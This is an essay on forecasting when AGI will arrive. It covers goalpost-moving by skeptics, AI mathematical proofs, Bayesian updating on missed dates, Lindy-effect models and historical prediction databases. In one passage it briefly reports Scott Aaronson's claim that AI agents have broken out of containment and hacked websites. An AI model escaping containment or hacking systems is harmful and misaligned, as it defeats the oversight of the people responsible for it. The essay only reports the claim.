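The best answer came from Alexander's readers. One Astral Codex Ten commenter proposed that the rule people actually use is that most threats don't come true when the people promoting them stand to gain from being believed. Another had in mind a friend who applies the rule to experts' long-range predictions of catastrophe. Alexander had offered the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as prophecies of mass death that came true, but the friend would reply that nobody predicted them far enough ahead to count. After a conversation about veganism with someone who knew the subject much better, the AI researcher Leo Gao made the related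 point in *leogao's shortform* that rules that work well in practice easily sound like logical fallacies when you have to defend them against a specialist.

This argument is much better than the one Alexander mocked. It is about how often a certain kind of prediction comes true, which is a good place to start for someone who can't judge the technical case. But it doesn't fit everyone who warns about AI. As another commenter pointed out, it doesn't explain well why scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are worried.

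A rule that is nearly always right can also fail in the one case that matters. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Rock is Strong* discusses Alexander's example of a security guard who comes to believe that noises in the night are always the wind. If burglars enter the building only once every decade or two, he will almost never be wrong, but he was hired to guard against those rare burglaries.

The coffee argument is also about danger, which is a separate question from when AGI will arrive. AGI could arrive in 2028 and do little harm, or in 2060 and be catastrophic. Past panics about coffee or trains are weak evidence about how fast AI will improve.

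### Warnings that never expire

Alexander's second argument is more directly about dates. In a follow-up on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), he imagined a doctor whose patient keeps raising the dose of an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams might not be safe, then 250, then 500, and each time the patient is fine and laughs at the warning. Then the patient takes 1,000 and dies. Alexander concluded that saying something "might happen now" is not a failed prediction if the thing doesn't happen.

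He is right that the doctor never said a particular dose would kill. But an Astral Codex Ten reader asked at what dose the doctor should admit that the drug is harmless, if it is. Another reader answered with an example. Suppose you are 99% sure that something will happen, with equal chances on each of the next 1,000 days. One day without it should hardly change your estimate, but after 990 such days you should be at about 50%. Another commenter compared it to waiting for Fidel Castro to die. If Castro reached 90, nobody should conclude that he was immortal, but at 150 they would have to start wondering.

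These answers work because someone has said when the event ought to have happened. We know how long people live, and the first reader fixed the limit at 1,000 days. When someone asked what would set the limit for AI, the reply was that you could still write down your probabilities in advance, but that this was harder because it isn't obvious whether to measure them against time, computing power or the amount of training data.

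The defense is weakest for claims that fit almost any arrival date. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave AC a 20% chance of arriving by about the end of 2027, 50% by 2032 and 75% by the late 2030s or perhaps 2040. Arrival in 2028, 2032 or 2038 would easily fit that forecast, which also leaves about a one in four chance that AC will not arrive by 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander keeps some probability for dates after 2045 in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything." That is honest, but almost no date could prove him wrong. The January correction opens with the team's unchanged beliefs that AGI will eventually arrive, that it might arrive soon, and that nobody can confidently name the year. No arrival date could contradict those beliefs.

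The group's newest forecast is much easier to refute. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive during 2027. They define a SAR roughly as AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Since they call arrival in 2027 likely, their median as well as their mode now falls in that year. If 2027 passes without a SAR, they can't reply that journalists confused the two.

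The forecasters did attach one condition, that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anthropic has already delayed a training run, so by the end of 2027 people may disagree about what counts as substantial.

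## The mirror charge that skeptics move the goalposts

Forecasters who expect AGI soon also accuse skeptics of evasion. They say skeptics name a task that only real intelligence could do, and then, when a machine does it, decide that the task never needed intelligence. If skeptics can always do this, no achievement could persuade them that AGI is close, and their view would be as hard to refute as they say short-timeline forecasts are.

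### The AI effect

The complaint is nearly as old as AI research. Pamela McCorduck interviewed many of the field's founders for her history *Machines Who Think* (1979). She wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up the pattern by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. People now call this the AI effect.

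Chess is the usual example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry. In February 1996, IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though Kasparov won the match. Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. Deep Blue won the rematch in 1997.

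Hofstadter changed his standard after seeing the result, which is what people mean by moving the goalposts. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so it wasn't the general intelligence he had in mind, and the sensible conclusion was that chess had been a bad test. He also said openly that he had been wrong about chess.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the charge more forcefully in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), a September blog post. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem about fluid flow, one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems, for the case where an outside force pushes the fluid. Aaronson recalled that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed that they should be alarmed if AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites together, and if AI solved Millennium problems. He thinks both have now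 happened. He complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people say that nobody ever doubted AI could do the latest thing, then name another thing that would change their minds. He counts himself among those who were wrong.

Aaronson proposes imagining that we could send recent news back twenty years, and asking whether we would have called it the start of something enormous back then. This is a good question because it holds people to the standard they had before they knew the result. But he describes the skeptics of 2006 from memory and doesn't name anyone who has moved the goalposts. To test the charge fairly, we would need named people and dated claims.

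### Marcus on AI mathematicians

Gary Marcus is a good person to check because he writes often and takes definite positions. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, noted that almost nobody had predicted the year's progress in mathematics. One exception was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who predicted it in July 2025. Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy."

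Todd quotes only those two words, but Schmidt's forecast had several parts. According to a summary of *Moonshots EP 183* (2025), a podcast from that month, Schmidt described a view common in San Francisco that AI would produce world-class mathematicians and programmers within one to two years. He expected specialized AI savants in every field within five years. The deadline for the part about mathematics therefore fell between July 2026 and July 2027.

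On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In October the company released more than 370 further results. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) puts the proof's length at 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis,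 checked in Lean* (2026).

Schmidt was right about mathematics, and Marcus was wrong if that was the part he meant. Marcus has praised the results but found a different reason each time to draw little from them:

- In May, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, he called the counterexample "clearly impressive." He relied mostly on an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport, who cited a mathematician's explanation that most people working on the conjecture had believed it and tried to prove it, while the model patiently looked for evidence that it was false.
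- In October, in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, he wrote that the system might be a real step toward AGI, or might only be a clever use of Lean in a field where answers can be checked. OpenAI had published too little about its method and failure rate for anyone to tell.
- In November, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, he called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing." But Alpöge had guided the AI for months, and Marcus argued that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed to.

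The reasons given for one result don't apply well to the next. Newport's explanation doesn't fit the Riemann hypothesis, which most number theorists believed and which Alpöge and Claude proved. Human guidance doesn't explain the October results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres cites. Marcus's October point is much stronger because it applies to all of these results. He doesn't mention his verdict on Schmidt in his May and October posts.

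That is a failure to concede a bad forecast, which is different from moving the goalposts. To show that Marcus moved them, a critic would need evidence that he once treated proofs like these as a sign of AGI. He chose different tests. At the end of 2024, in an exchange with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, he published ten challenges for AI, due by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (September 2026), Marcus said AI had solved "approximately zero" of them. He has also twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet against predictions of superhuman AI. Both the challenges and the bets put him at real risk of being shown wrong.

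The list will be hard to grade, though, because some items depend on taste, such as writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Another item requires AI to translate arbitrary published proofs into a form that software can check. Writing one enormous proof in Lean makes "approximately zero" look too low for that item, although it doesn't show that AI can translate any proof it is given.

Marcus also had some reason to distrust Schmidt. In April 2025, in remarks titled *Computers don't have to listen to us anymore*, Schmidt had said that within a year AI would replace the vast majority of programmers and match the best graduate students in mathematics. The prediction about programmers failed, and anyone who doubted it could reasonably discount his prediction about mathematics too.

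Other people were just as surprised. In February 2026, Howlett's *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (2026) reported in Scientific American on a challenge in which experts gave AI ten problems to solve in a week. Its opening line was that AI "is not about to replace mathematicians." Nine months later, Howlett covered the Riemann proof for the same magazine. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the October results was "complete science fiction," and concluded that mathematical research would have to change massively. Santens's response is the kind Aaronson asks for, and the opposite of the shell game.

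### Brooks's 300 years and a chance below 1 in 1,000

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who spent much of his career at MIT, is known for a much longer forecast. *The Ghost in the Goalpost* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We're not going to get AGI for another 300 years," but does not date the remark. In 2018 he told Martin Ford, for the book *Architects of Intelligence*, that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2200.

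Brooks's 300-year forecast could be proved wrong soon but can't be proved right for a very long time. If 300 years is a median and the chance is the same every year, AGI has about a 0.23% chance of arriving in any one year and about a 2.3% chance of arriving within ten. AGI arriving in 2032 would therefore be strong evidence against Brooks, but another decade without it would be almost no evidence for him, since most people with far shorter timelines also allow for that.

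Brooks's narrower claims are easier to test. Every January he grades the dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI, robots and space travel that he made in 2018. When Marcus asked him about Musk's forecast of a billion humanoid robots, Brooks called it a "hallucination." He said that no humanoid robot in use was close to even 1% as productive as a person and that progress was slow. Anyone can visit a warehouse in two years to check whether this still holds. The mathematical proofs don't contradict his claim, because proving theorems doesn't require physical skill. Similarly, clumsy robots wouldn't contradict a forecast of AGI that covers only intellectual work.

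In late 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum author who saw essentially no chance of AGI within seven years put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000, and possibly below 1 in 10,000. The main argument was that general intelligence means learning quickly, which AI does badly. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the video game StarCraft II, practiced against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top level. The author compared this with a generous 23 years of practice for a professional player, which means people learned more than 2,500 times faster.

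The proofs don't refute that argument, because they don't show that AI learns quickly, but they do refute another. The author asked why language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, and doubted that making them a million times larger would be enough. Six months later OpenAI announced the unit distance counterexample.

In April 2025 the same author had also explained how to interpret future scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A high score in the next few years would show some progress toward AGI, low scores for several years would show slow progress or none, and no score could show that AGI had arrived. The best models scored about 4% at the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. By the author's own rule, this is some progress toward AGI, and critics can hold the author to that.

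Someone who started below 1 in 1,000 could update correctly on such progress and still call AGI by 2032 very unlikely. Suppose the author had put the chance at exactly 0.1%, and that AI was 50% likely to produce important original proofs by the end of 2026 if AGI was coming by 2032, but only 2% likely if it wasn't. (I chose the 50% and 2% for illustration.) Bayes' rule then raises the chance of AGI by 2032 24-fold, but only to about 2.4%. Because even strong evidence leaves people's conclusion almost unchanged when they start from a figure this extreme, the original figure needs a very good defense.

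### When the test is at fault

Skeptics can reasonably reply that a test stands in for an ability that is hard to observe directly, and people can misjudge its validity, meaning how well it measures that ability. A person who passes a law exam can usually do some legal work because the skills occur together in people, but a machine may have one without the others. If AI passes the exam and law firms still can't hand over their cases to it, the exam was a worse test for machines than for people, and replacing it is good practice.

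The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this argument in *Thoughts on AI progress*, an essay from December 2025. He granted that accusations of goalpost-moving are often fair. But if he had seen the best models of 2025 back in 2020, he would have been certain that they could automate half of all knowledge work. They couldn't, even though AI had overcome what he had thought were the last obstacles, such as reasoning, so he concluded that work involved more than he had realized. He expected to revise his view again in 2030, when he thought AI companies would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars but would not have automated all knowledge work.

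Patel's version is persuasive because he says what he used to believe and which observation changed his mind, judges AI throughout by how much work it can do, and makes a prediction that could prove wrong. Todd reports that by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year. Superforecasters (people with the best records at forecasting world events) had expected that rate to reach $90 billion by the end of the year. If revenue reaches several hundred billion dollars long before 2030, AI will have become useful faster than Patel expected.

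Newport made a related argument in the email that Marcus published. He wrote that if OpenAI's model were brilliant in general, the company would have shown it automating work that businesses pay a lot for. It chose mathematics instead, like someone looking for lost keys under a streetlight. Mathematics and programming suit AI because software can check the answers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about AI, makes the same assumption about checkable work but draws the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. The two views differ mainly on how much of the important work has answers that are easy to check. We would learn more about that from progress in AI research than from another theorem.

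Yudkowsky also argues that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people most often named in advance as a warning sign. Before it was solved, skeptics could reasonably wonder whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. They can't easily say that about a problem people had singled out beforehand.

Some of the new objections are about what mathematics is for. After the Riemann proof, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, proposed that a proof has to be something people can share, follow and learn from, which AI proofs are not. Proposing this definition after the result looks like moving the goalposts, but the value behind it is older. In April, *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quoted the mathematician William Thurston, who died in 2012, as saying that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, "Not theorems,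 by themselves."

People may well value a proof less if they can't understand it. This hardly matters for timeline forecasts, which are about what AI can do. If anything, an AI that settles questions in ways people can't follow is more alarming than one that explains itself. A related complaint is that the October results have no practical use. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) concedes that he knows of none, but expects that people who understood the ideas would eventually find some.

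### Fast progress and slow effects

Some skeptics now accept rapid progress in AI and doubt only that it will change society quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organizations than on those abilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that software can check and its performance on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence.

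This view predicts new proofs and higher test scores, so they can't count against it. A weak economic response can't do much to confirm it, because other views predict that too. Todd, who thinks AGI by 2030 is a real possibility, also expected no large effects on jobs or economic output by now, and he says there haven't been any.

Patel interprets the same weak response differently. He thinks slow adoption is mostly an excuse for abilities that AI still lacks, because a humanlike AI worker could read a company's files in minutes and would be easier to take on than a new employee. If he is right, small economic effects are evidence that AGI isn't here, whereas if Kapoor and his co-authors are right, they are mostly evidence about offices and regulators rather than about AI.

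A few observations would count against the slow-effects view. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) wrote that they and the AI 2027 team agreed that AI would keep failing at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029, even if its economic impact became comparable to the internet's. AI workers reliably doing routine tasks in ordinary companies in 2028 would contradict that prediction.

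The comparison with the internet also suggests a limit to how far skeptics can move the goalposts. US labor productivity grew by roughly 3% a year from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, when companies were adopting the internet. If AI raised that growth to 8% or 10% a year for several years, its effects would be neither slow nor comparable to the internet's.

Speed is harder to test. "Slow" has to be defined with a number, such as how many years pass between AI becoming able to do a job and most employers using it for that job. Someone also has to establish separately when AI became able to do the job. Otherwise a defender could attribute slow adoption to cautious managers and fast adoption to AI having been ready for years.

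## How far a delay should move a forecast

Critics of short timelines think a year without AGI should move a forecast more than the forecasters accept. How much it should move depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand, and school algebra is enough to calculate it.

### What one missed date is worth

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 5%. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the likelihood ratio favoring the second forecaster is 0.95/0.50, or 1.9, a bit less than two to one, as with Anthropic and Greenblatt. Someone who had thought both equally credible should then give the second a weight of about 66% and the first 34%.

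A single miss is strong evidence only against a confident forecast. If the first forecaster had said 90%, a miss would have had only a 10% chance. The ratio would be 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, and the split would be about 90% to 10% in the second forecaster's favor. If the first forecaster had said 20%, the ratio would be about 1.2, and the miss should barely change anyone's opinion.

Misses do add up. If both forecasters repeat their figures for the next two years, and again for the two years after that, and AGI still doesn't arrive, the ratios multiply to 1.9 × 1.9 × 1.9, or about 6.9, which makes the split 87% to 13%. Multiplying the ratios doesn't require the misses to be independent, because the forecasters knew about the earlier misses when they made each new forecast.

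A forecaster who lowers their probability after each miss loses less. If the first forecaster had gone from 50% to 30% and then to 20%, the chance of all three misses would have been 28% (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8), and the ratio would be about 3.

### A wait that never gets shorter

According to *The Lindy effect* (2012), a post on John D. Cook's website, the expected time before an atom decays doesn't depend on how long the atom has already existed. Someone might think of AGI the same way, perhaps because it needs one more breakthrough that is equally likely to come in any year.

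If the median wait is five years, the yearly chance p has to satisfy (1 − p)^5 = 0.5, which makes p about 13%. If five years then pass without AGI and the forecaster still thinks the chance is 13% a year, the median is still five years away. A forecaster who said 2031 at the end of 2026 will say 2036 at the end of 2031. Critics complain about this constant-horizon pattern, but it involves no error of reasoning.

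Suppose a forecaster assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI and a median wait of five years. That forecast gives a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of ten years without AGI and about a 3% chance of twenty-five. A rival who also assumes a constant yearly chance, but with a median wait of thirty years, gives those outcomes chances of 79% and 56%. The evidence would therefore favor the rival by about 3 to 1 after ten years without AGI and 18 to 1 after twenty-five. If AGI still hadn't arrived by 2051, the first forecaster could consistently keep saying "five years", but nobody should believe the forecast.

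Nobody should be sure that the yearly chance of AGI arriving is 13%, because it has never been seen to arrive. Physicists can be sure of an atom's decay rate because they have watched huge numbers of identical atoms.

### When the yearly chance is uncertain

A more sensible forecaster might give equal weight to the five-year view and the thirty-year view, which makes the median wait about eleven years. After ten years without AGI, the weights have shifted to roughly 24% and 76%, and the median wait is nearly twenty further years. The wait has grown only because the slower view is now more likely to be right. The yearly chance hasn't fallen under either view.

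The Lindy effect is the tendency of things with longer pasts to have longer futures. People often assume that it requires the hazard rate, the chance of ending in a given year, to fall over time. In *The Lindy Effect* (2023), the philosopher Toby Ord showed that it can also arise when the rate is constant or even rising, as long as we are uncertain how high the rate is. If we apply this to the absence of AGI, the longer we have gone without AGI, the longer we may expect to wait for it.

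Allowing every possible yearly rate, with low rates more likely than high ones, can lead to a simple formula. The chance that AGI still hasn't arrived after t years is

b/(b + t)

where b is a number of years that the forecaster picks. When t equals b this is one half, so b is the median wait at the start. Suppose t years have already gone by. The chance of waiting at least m more years is b/(b + t + m) divided by b/(b + t), which simplifies to (b + t)/(b + t + m). That equals one half when m = b + t, so the median remaining wait is b + t. (The average wait is infinite under this formula, because there is always some chance of an enormously long one, so the median is the useful figure.)

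Here are two forecasters who both start with a median of five years.

| Years without AGI | Constant chance: median further wait | Constant chance: probability of waiting this long | Uncertain chance: median further wait | Uncertain chance: probability of waiting this long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 100% | 5 years | 100% |
| 5 | 5 years | 50% | 10 years | 50% |
| 10 | 5 years | 25% | 15 years | 33% |
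| 25 | 5 years | 3% | 30 years | 17% |

The uncertain forecaster is harder to refute, but has to move the date much further. Each year without AGI moves the median date two years later, because one year has passed and the remaining wait has grown by another. If this forecaster's median is 2031 at the end of 2026, it must be 2041 at the end of 2031. To keep saying "five years", they would need new evidence that AGI is close.

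Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to be sure when AI will transform the world. If so, the right-hand side of the table better shows how a delay should change people's forecasts.

Using the formula also requires choosing when the waiting began. People have been trying to build thinking machines since at least the 1950s. In Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson treats the effort so far as a series of failed trials. He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. If each year since the field's founding workshop in 1956 counts as one trial, there have been 70 failures. The chance for 2027 is then 1 in 72, or about 1.4%, and the median wait is 71 years. Another ten years without success would lengthen the median wait to only 81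 years.

Calendar time alone therefore gives no support to short timelines. A forecaster with a five-year median has to believe that these years are special, and the usual reason is that spending and research effort have grown so fast. Davidson also lets trials be researcher-years or computing power, and he notes that different people using his framework would get different results. Counting effort instead of years raises the estimated probability of AGI during a boom. It also makes a boom year without AGI stronger evidence that AGI isn't close than a year without AGI in the 1970s.

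### Forecasts that depend on fast growth

In *The case for AGI by 2030* (March 2025), Todd turned this into an argument about dates. He thought AGI was most likely to arrive while the computing power and labor going into AI were growing fastest. Computing power was growing about threefold a year, and he expected that to slow around 2028–2032. AI chips were on course to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take at least 40%. Chip factories and researchers would also run short. If AI capable of contributing to AI research hadn't arrived by the time growth slowed, he wrote, the annual probability of its discovery "decreases substantially."

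80,000 Hours updated *Will we have AGI by 2030?* in October 2026 with more detail on the limits. Only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it might be able to support growth in chip production of only 20% a year from 2029. With chips getting about 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by roughly 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold recently. If the research workforce also stopped growing fast, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven. Nineteen months had passed, and Todd's window was still 2028–2032.

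When an event can only happen before a deadline, waiting without seeing it can make it less likely to happen at all but more likely to happen soon. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a tourist at a bus stop at 11:30 p.m. There is a 60% chance that the bus is still running, and if it is, it is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. By 11:55, with no bus, the chance that it will come at all has fallen from 60% to 20%, but the chance that it will come in the next five minutes has risen from 10% to 20%.

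Suppose a forecaster uses the same numbers for AGI. They give a 60% chance that fast growth in computing power leads to AGI, spread evenly over the six years from 2027 to 2032. If it doesn't, they expect an illustrative 2% chance of AGI each year from 2033 onward. The table shows what this forecaster should predict as the years pass without AGI.

| End of year | Chance of AGI in the next year | Chance of AGI by the end of 2032 | Median date |
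|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 60% | end of 2031 |
| 2027 | 11% | 56% | mid-2032 |
| 2028 | 12.5% | 50% | end of 2032 |
| 2029 | 14% | 43% | 2039 |
| 2030 | 17% | 33% | 2047 |
| 2031 | 20% | 20% | 2056 |
| 2032 | 2% | 0% | 2067 |

Every December up to 2031, the forecaster can honestly say that AGI is more likely in the coming year than it was in any previous year. This follows from the forecast, though critics would find it infuriating. Meanwhile, the median date moves later at an increasing rate, reaching about ten years per year by 2031, even though the forecaster hasn't changed any assumptions.

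After 2032, the yearly chance drops from 20% to 2%. A forecaster who still says 15% has abandoned the argument, unless computing power is still growing threefold a year. That exception is fair because anyone can check it. If more money is available than Todd expected, the drop should come later.

The window probably can't close much later, though. A commenter on *A bear case*, a skeptical essay by Thane Ruthenis, expects the slowdown between about 2028 and 2034 even if AI companies earn much more, because scaling faster takes exponentially more money. Todd's 2025 article estimated that spending on AI chips was doubling about every year. At that pace, ten times as much money as expected would extend the growth by only a little over three years. Plentiful money could therefore justify moving the window's close to 2035, but hardly to 2045.

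The milestone is a bigger problem, because AI that can contribute to AI research has arguably arrived. OpenAI already describes its best internal model as able to do the work of a human intern. The updated article also has a more demanding version of the milestone, in which AI must be able to sustain or accelerate its own progress before growth in resources slows. A critic who wants to hold Todd to his window should use that version.

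### Which numbers should drift

You can sometimes predict which way a good forecaster will revise, so the forecasters' argument that nobody should be able to isn't quite right. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Suppose you are 99% sure that Trump has won an election and are about to open a newspaper that will settle it. You can be 99% sure that your confidence will rise, but it would rise by only one point, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99. Weighted by probability, the possible changes average zero, and only that average has to be zero.

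The same holds for the chance of AGI by a fixed date. The forecaster in the last table starts with a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2032. The forecaster gives a 10% chance that AGI arrives in 2027, which would raise the figure to 100%, and a 90% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to about 55.6%. The weighted average is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 55.6%, or 60%. So the forecaster will probably have to lower the figure a little, but the expected change is zero.

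Readers of published medians, however, should expect the date to drift later even if every forecaster reasons perfectly. Forecasters publish a median for AGI only while AGI hasn't arrived, so if it arrives early, nobody records a median of "already here" to balance the years in which the date slipped.

This suggests asking forecasters for the chance of AGI by a fixed date and comparing their answers from year to year. If our forecaster goes from 60% to 56% after 2027 passes without AGI, the passing of that year explains the whole drop. If the figure falls to 40%, the forecaster must also have seen bad news about AI progress. If it stays at 60%, they must have seen good news, and should be able to say what it was. Unexplained adjustments like this are much harder to notice when forecasters give dates instead of probabilities.

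Carlsmith also points out that skeptics, like everyone else, should give at most a 1 in x chance that their estimate will ever grow x-fold, which means at most 10% for a tenfold rise. The Effective Altruism Forum author who put AGI by 2032 below 1 in 1,000 should therefore have thought it less than 1% likely that this estimate would ever reach 10%. If it does, the original figure was probably too low. Carlsmith says that someone in that position should admit the mistake and change the estimate. He more than doubled his own 5% estimate of the risk of catastrophe from AI soon after publishing it.

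Repeated reversals can also be a sign that a forecaster is inconsistent. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated that a consistent forecaster has less than a half-percent chance of swinging from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Todd, who gives his fastest scenario 40%, says his figures can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. Evidence about AI doesn't change that much overnight. Carlsmith mentions Katja Grace's possible explanation that people can hold only some of the evidence in mind at once. A forecaster whose estimate varies by 25 points from day to day can't show that a 5-point revision was a response to the past year's events.

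### The extrapolation to 2057

The joke extrapolation in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* is only partly ridiculous. It assumes that Metaculus's median forecast keeps slipping by three years every year, reaching 2057 in 2033.

If AGI hasn't arrived by 2033, the median forecast will then be later than 2033. A forecaster who began in 2025 with a constant yearly chance and a median eight years away would say 2041. One who was uncertain about the yearly chance and used b/(b + t) with b = 8 would say 2049. The forecaster with the closing window would give a date in the 2060s. A guess that Metaculus will show 2057 in that case is well within this range.

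The ridiculous part is moving the forecast to 2057 now. People who put the median at 2033 think there is an even chance that AGI will arrive by then, and if it does, no one will need to make a new forecast in 2033. The extrapolation describes only the futures in which AGI has not arrived by 2033, so adopting its date today would mean treating that delay as certain.

The size of the slip is informative, though. A constant yearly chance moves the median one year later per year, and the formula for an uncertain chance moves it two years. The Metaculus forecast slipped three, so its forecasters probably also became more pessimistic about AI progress during 2025. But news about AI progress can move forecasts earlier too. Todd's 2025 article noted that the average Metaculus estimate had dropped from 50 years to five in four years. Extending that trend in the spring of 2025 would have put AGI less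 than six months away. The AI Futures Project postponed its dates in 2025, then moved them earlier in 2026.

The joke would be a serious criticism if the probabilities forecasters gave for a fixed date kept falling by more than the passing of years without the event could explain. Forecasters could then have predicted the fall and should have allowed for it from the start. One year of slipping forecasts on one website is too short a record to show that.

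## Whether predicted dates keep receding

One year of slipping forecasts on Metaculus is a short record, but people have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s. According to an old joke, it is always twenty years away. If so, today's short timelines may repeat an old mistake.

### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, checked the joke against data. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 from the literature. Only 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. Many of the others were undated claims, such as that computers can't think because they have no bodies. People with relevant expertise, for example in AI research or software, made 62 of the 95, and journalists, writers and other amateurs made 33.

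Very few of the 95 predictions came with a year and a probability, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single date. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, the year if someone gave it a 50% chance, and the median expert's answer if the prediction summarized a group of experts. Some predictions were about AI weaker than human level or stronger, such as superintelligence. He didn't adjust their dates, because there were about as many of one kind as the other. For phrases like "during this century", he judged the date from the surrounding text.

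Twenty-one of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 amateur ones (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years in the future. Experts often disagreed by 50 years. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their dates had been set about as far ahead as those of the predictions still open. A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), reported that the dates showed no sign of converging over the decades. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else.

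Armstrong and Sotala weren't surprised, because psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody predicting the first human-level AI can do either. They also discussed a less flattering explanation for why people so often predict it will take twenty years. That is near enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant, but far enough that nobody can prove the prediction wrong during the predictor's current career.

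The study shows less about experts than it seems to. With groups this small, chance would often produce a gap of ten percentage points between experts and amateurs, so a real difference could easily go unnoticed. More importantly, two people can predict AI the same number of years ahead and differ greatly in accuracy. Someone who said "twenty years" in 1960 was wrong, but someone who said it in 2010 may turn out to be right. In *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post about the same data, Armstrong accepted that AI might be imminent this time. But he thought it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the predictions of well-informed, unbiased experts had the same distribution as those of their mistaken predecessors.

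### What the database leaves out

Armstrong's rules may have created part of the cluster. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would more probably than not be built in the twentieth century. We could treat this as a 50% date of 2000, 35 years ahead, or as a range from 1965 to 2000, whose midpoint is 1982, only 17 years ahead. Similarly, any prediction that AI will arrive within a period of 32 to 50 years falls into the popular band if we treat it as a range and take the midpoint.

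The database also overrepresents people who expected AI. Armstrong found no predictions before the 1990s that looked more than 50 years ahead. He explained that early skeptics tended to call AI impossible, so they gave no date to plot. A commenter on his post added that people are more likely to talk about timelines in public if they think timelines are short.

In a review for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Luke Muehlhauser (2016) traced 46 of the 65 forecasts by individuals in a version of this collection to three groups. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with MIRI had searched for the forecasts, and one of MIRI's co-founders belonged to the circle of futurists. Muehlhauser thought people with different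 contacts might have found quite different forecasts, and he warned against drawing strong conclusions from the pattern.

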